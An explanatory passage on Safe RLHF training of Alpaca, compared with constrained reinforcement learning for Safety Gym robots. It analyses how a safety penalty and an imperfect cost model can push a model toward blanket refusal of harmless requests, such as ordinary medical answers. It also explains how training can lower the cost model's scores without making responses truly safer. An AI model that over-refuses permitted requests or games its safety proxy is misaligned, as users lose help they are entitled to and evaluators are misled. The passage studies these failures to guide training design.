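Alpaca could already follow instructions before Dai and colleagues added a penalty, whereas a Safety Gym robot is usually unable to reach a goal when training begins. Alpaca also sometimes gave both safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, so training had examples of each to compare. In the two-variable model, Alpaca started out active and probably had some skill at avoiding harm, which should make a trap less likely.

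Safe RLHF also includes two terms that keep the model close to its starting behavior. One penalizes *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved since the start of the round. This penalty is probably too weak to prevent blanket refusal by itself. If the original model refused harmless requests 5% of the time and the new one refused them 99% of the time, that change alone would give a KL divergence of about 2.9. With Dai and colleagues' settings, the penalty has an effective weight of 0.05, so it would be only about 0.15 points. Changes in the responses' wording would add to it.

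The other term trains the model to keep imitating the answers in Alpaca's instruction data. The rescaling by 1 + λ, which shrinks the reward's weight as λ rises, doesn't apply to this term. The robots' training had no similar term to maintain their ability to do their task.

Refusing also differs from standing still, which is neutral, because the score for a refusal depends on the reward model and the prompt. A refusal can be the right response to a harmful request, so a lower average reward may only mean the model is doing what the designer wanted. On harmless prompts, the designer can make refusals lose reward directly. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), half of the reward on such prompts comes from a language model that judges whether the response is a refusal. In the earlier example, doubling the reward lost by a refusal would double the λ at which refusing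 a harmless request starts to score higher than answering it.

Finally, a simulator can measure exactly when a robot touches a hazard, whereas the cost of a response is an estimate. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or harmful in the first round, but its accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two. If it misclassifies an ordinary medical answer as harmful, the penalty encourages refusal. RePO, which limits each response separately, would penalize the same answer.

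These errors also make it harder to judge the finished model. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for one of their evaluations, which rated 96.08% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses as safe. GPT-4o rated only 72.03% as safe, although mostly on different prompts. Training can lower the cost model's scores without making the responses equally safe by another measure, so a low cost is weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a robot.
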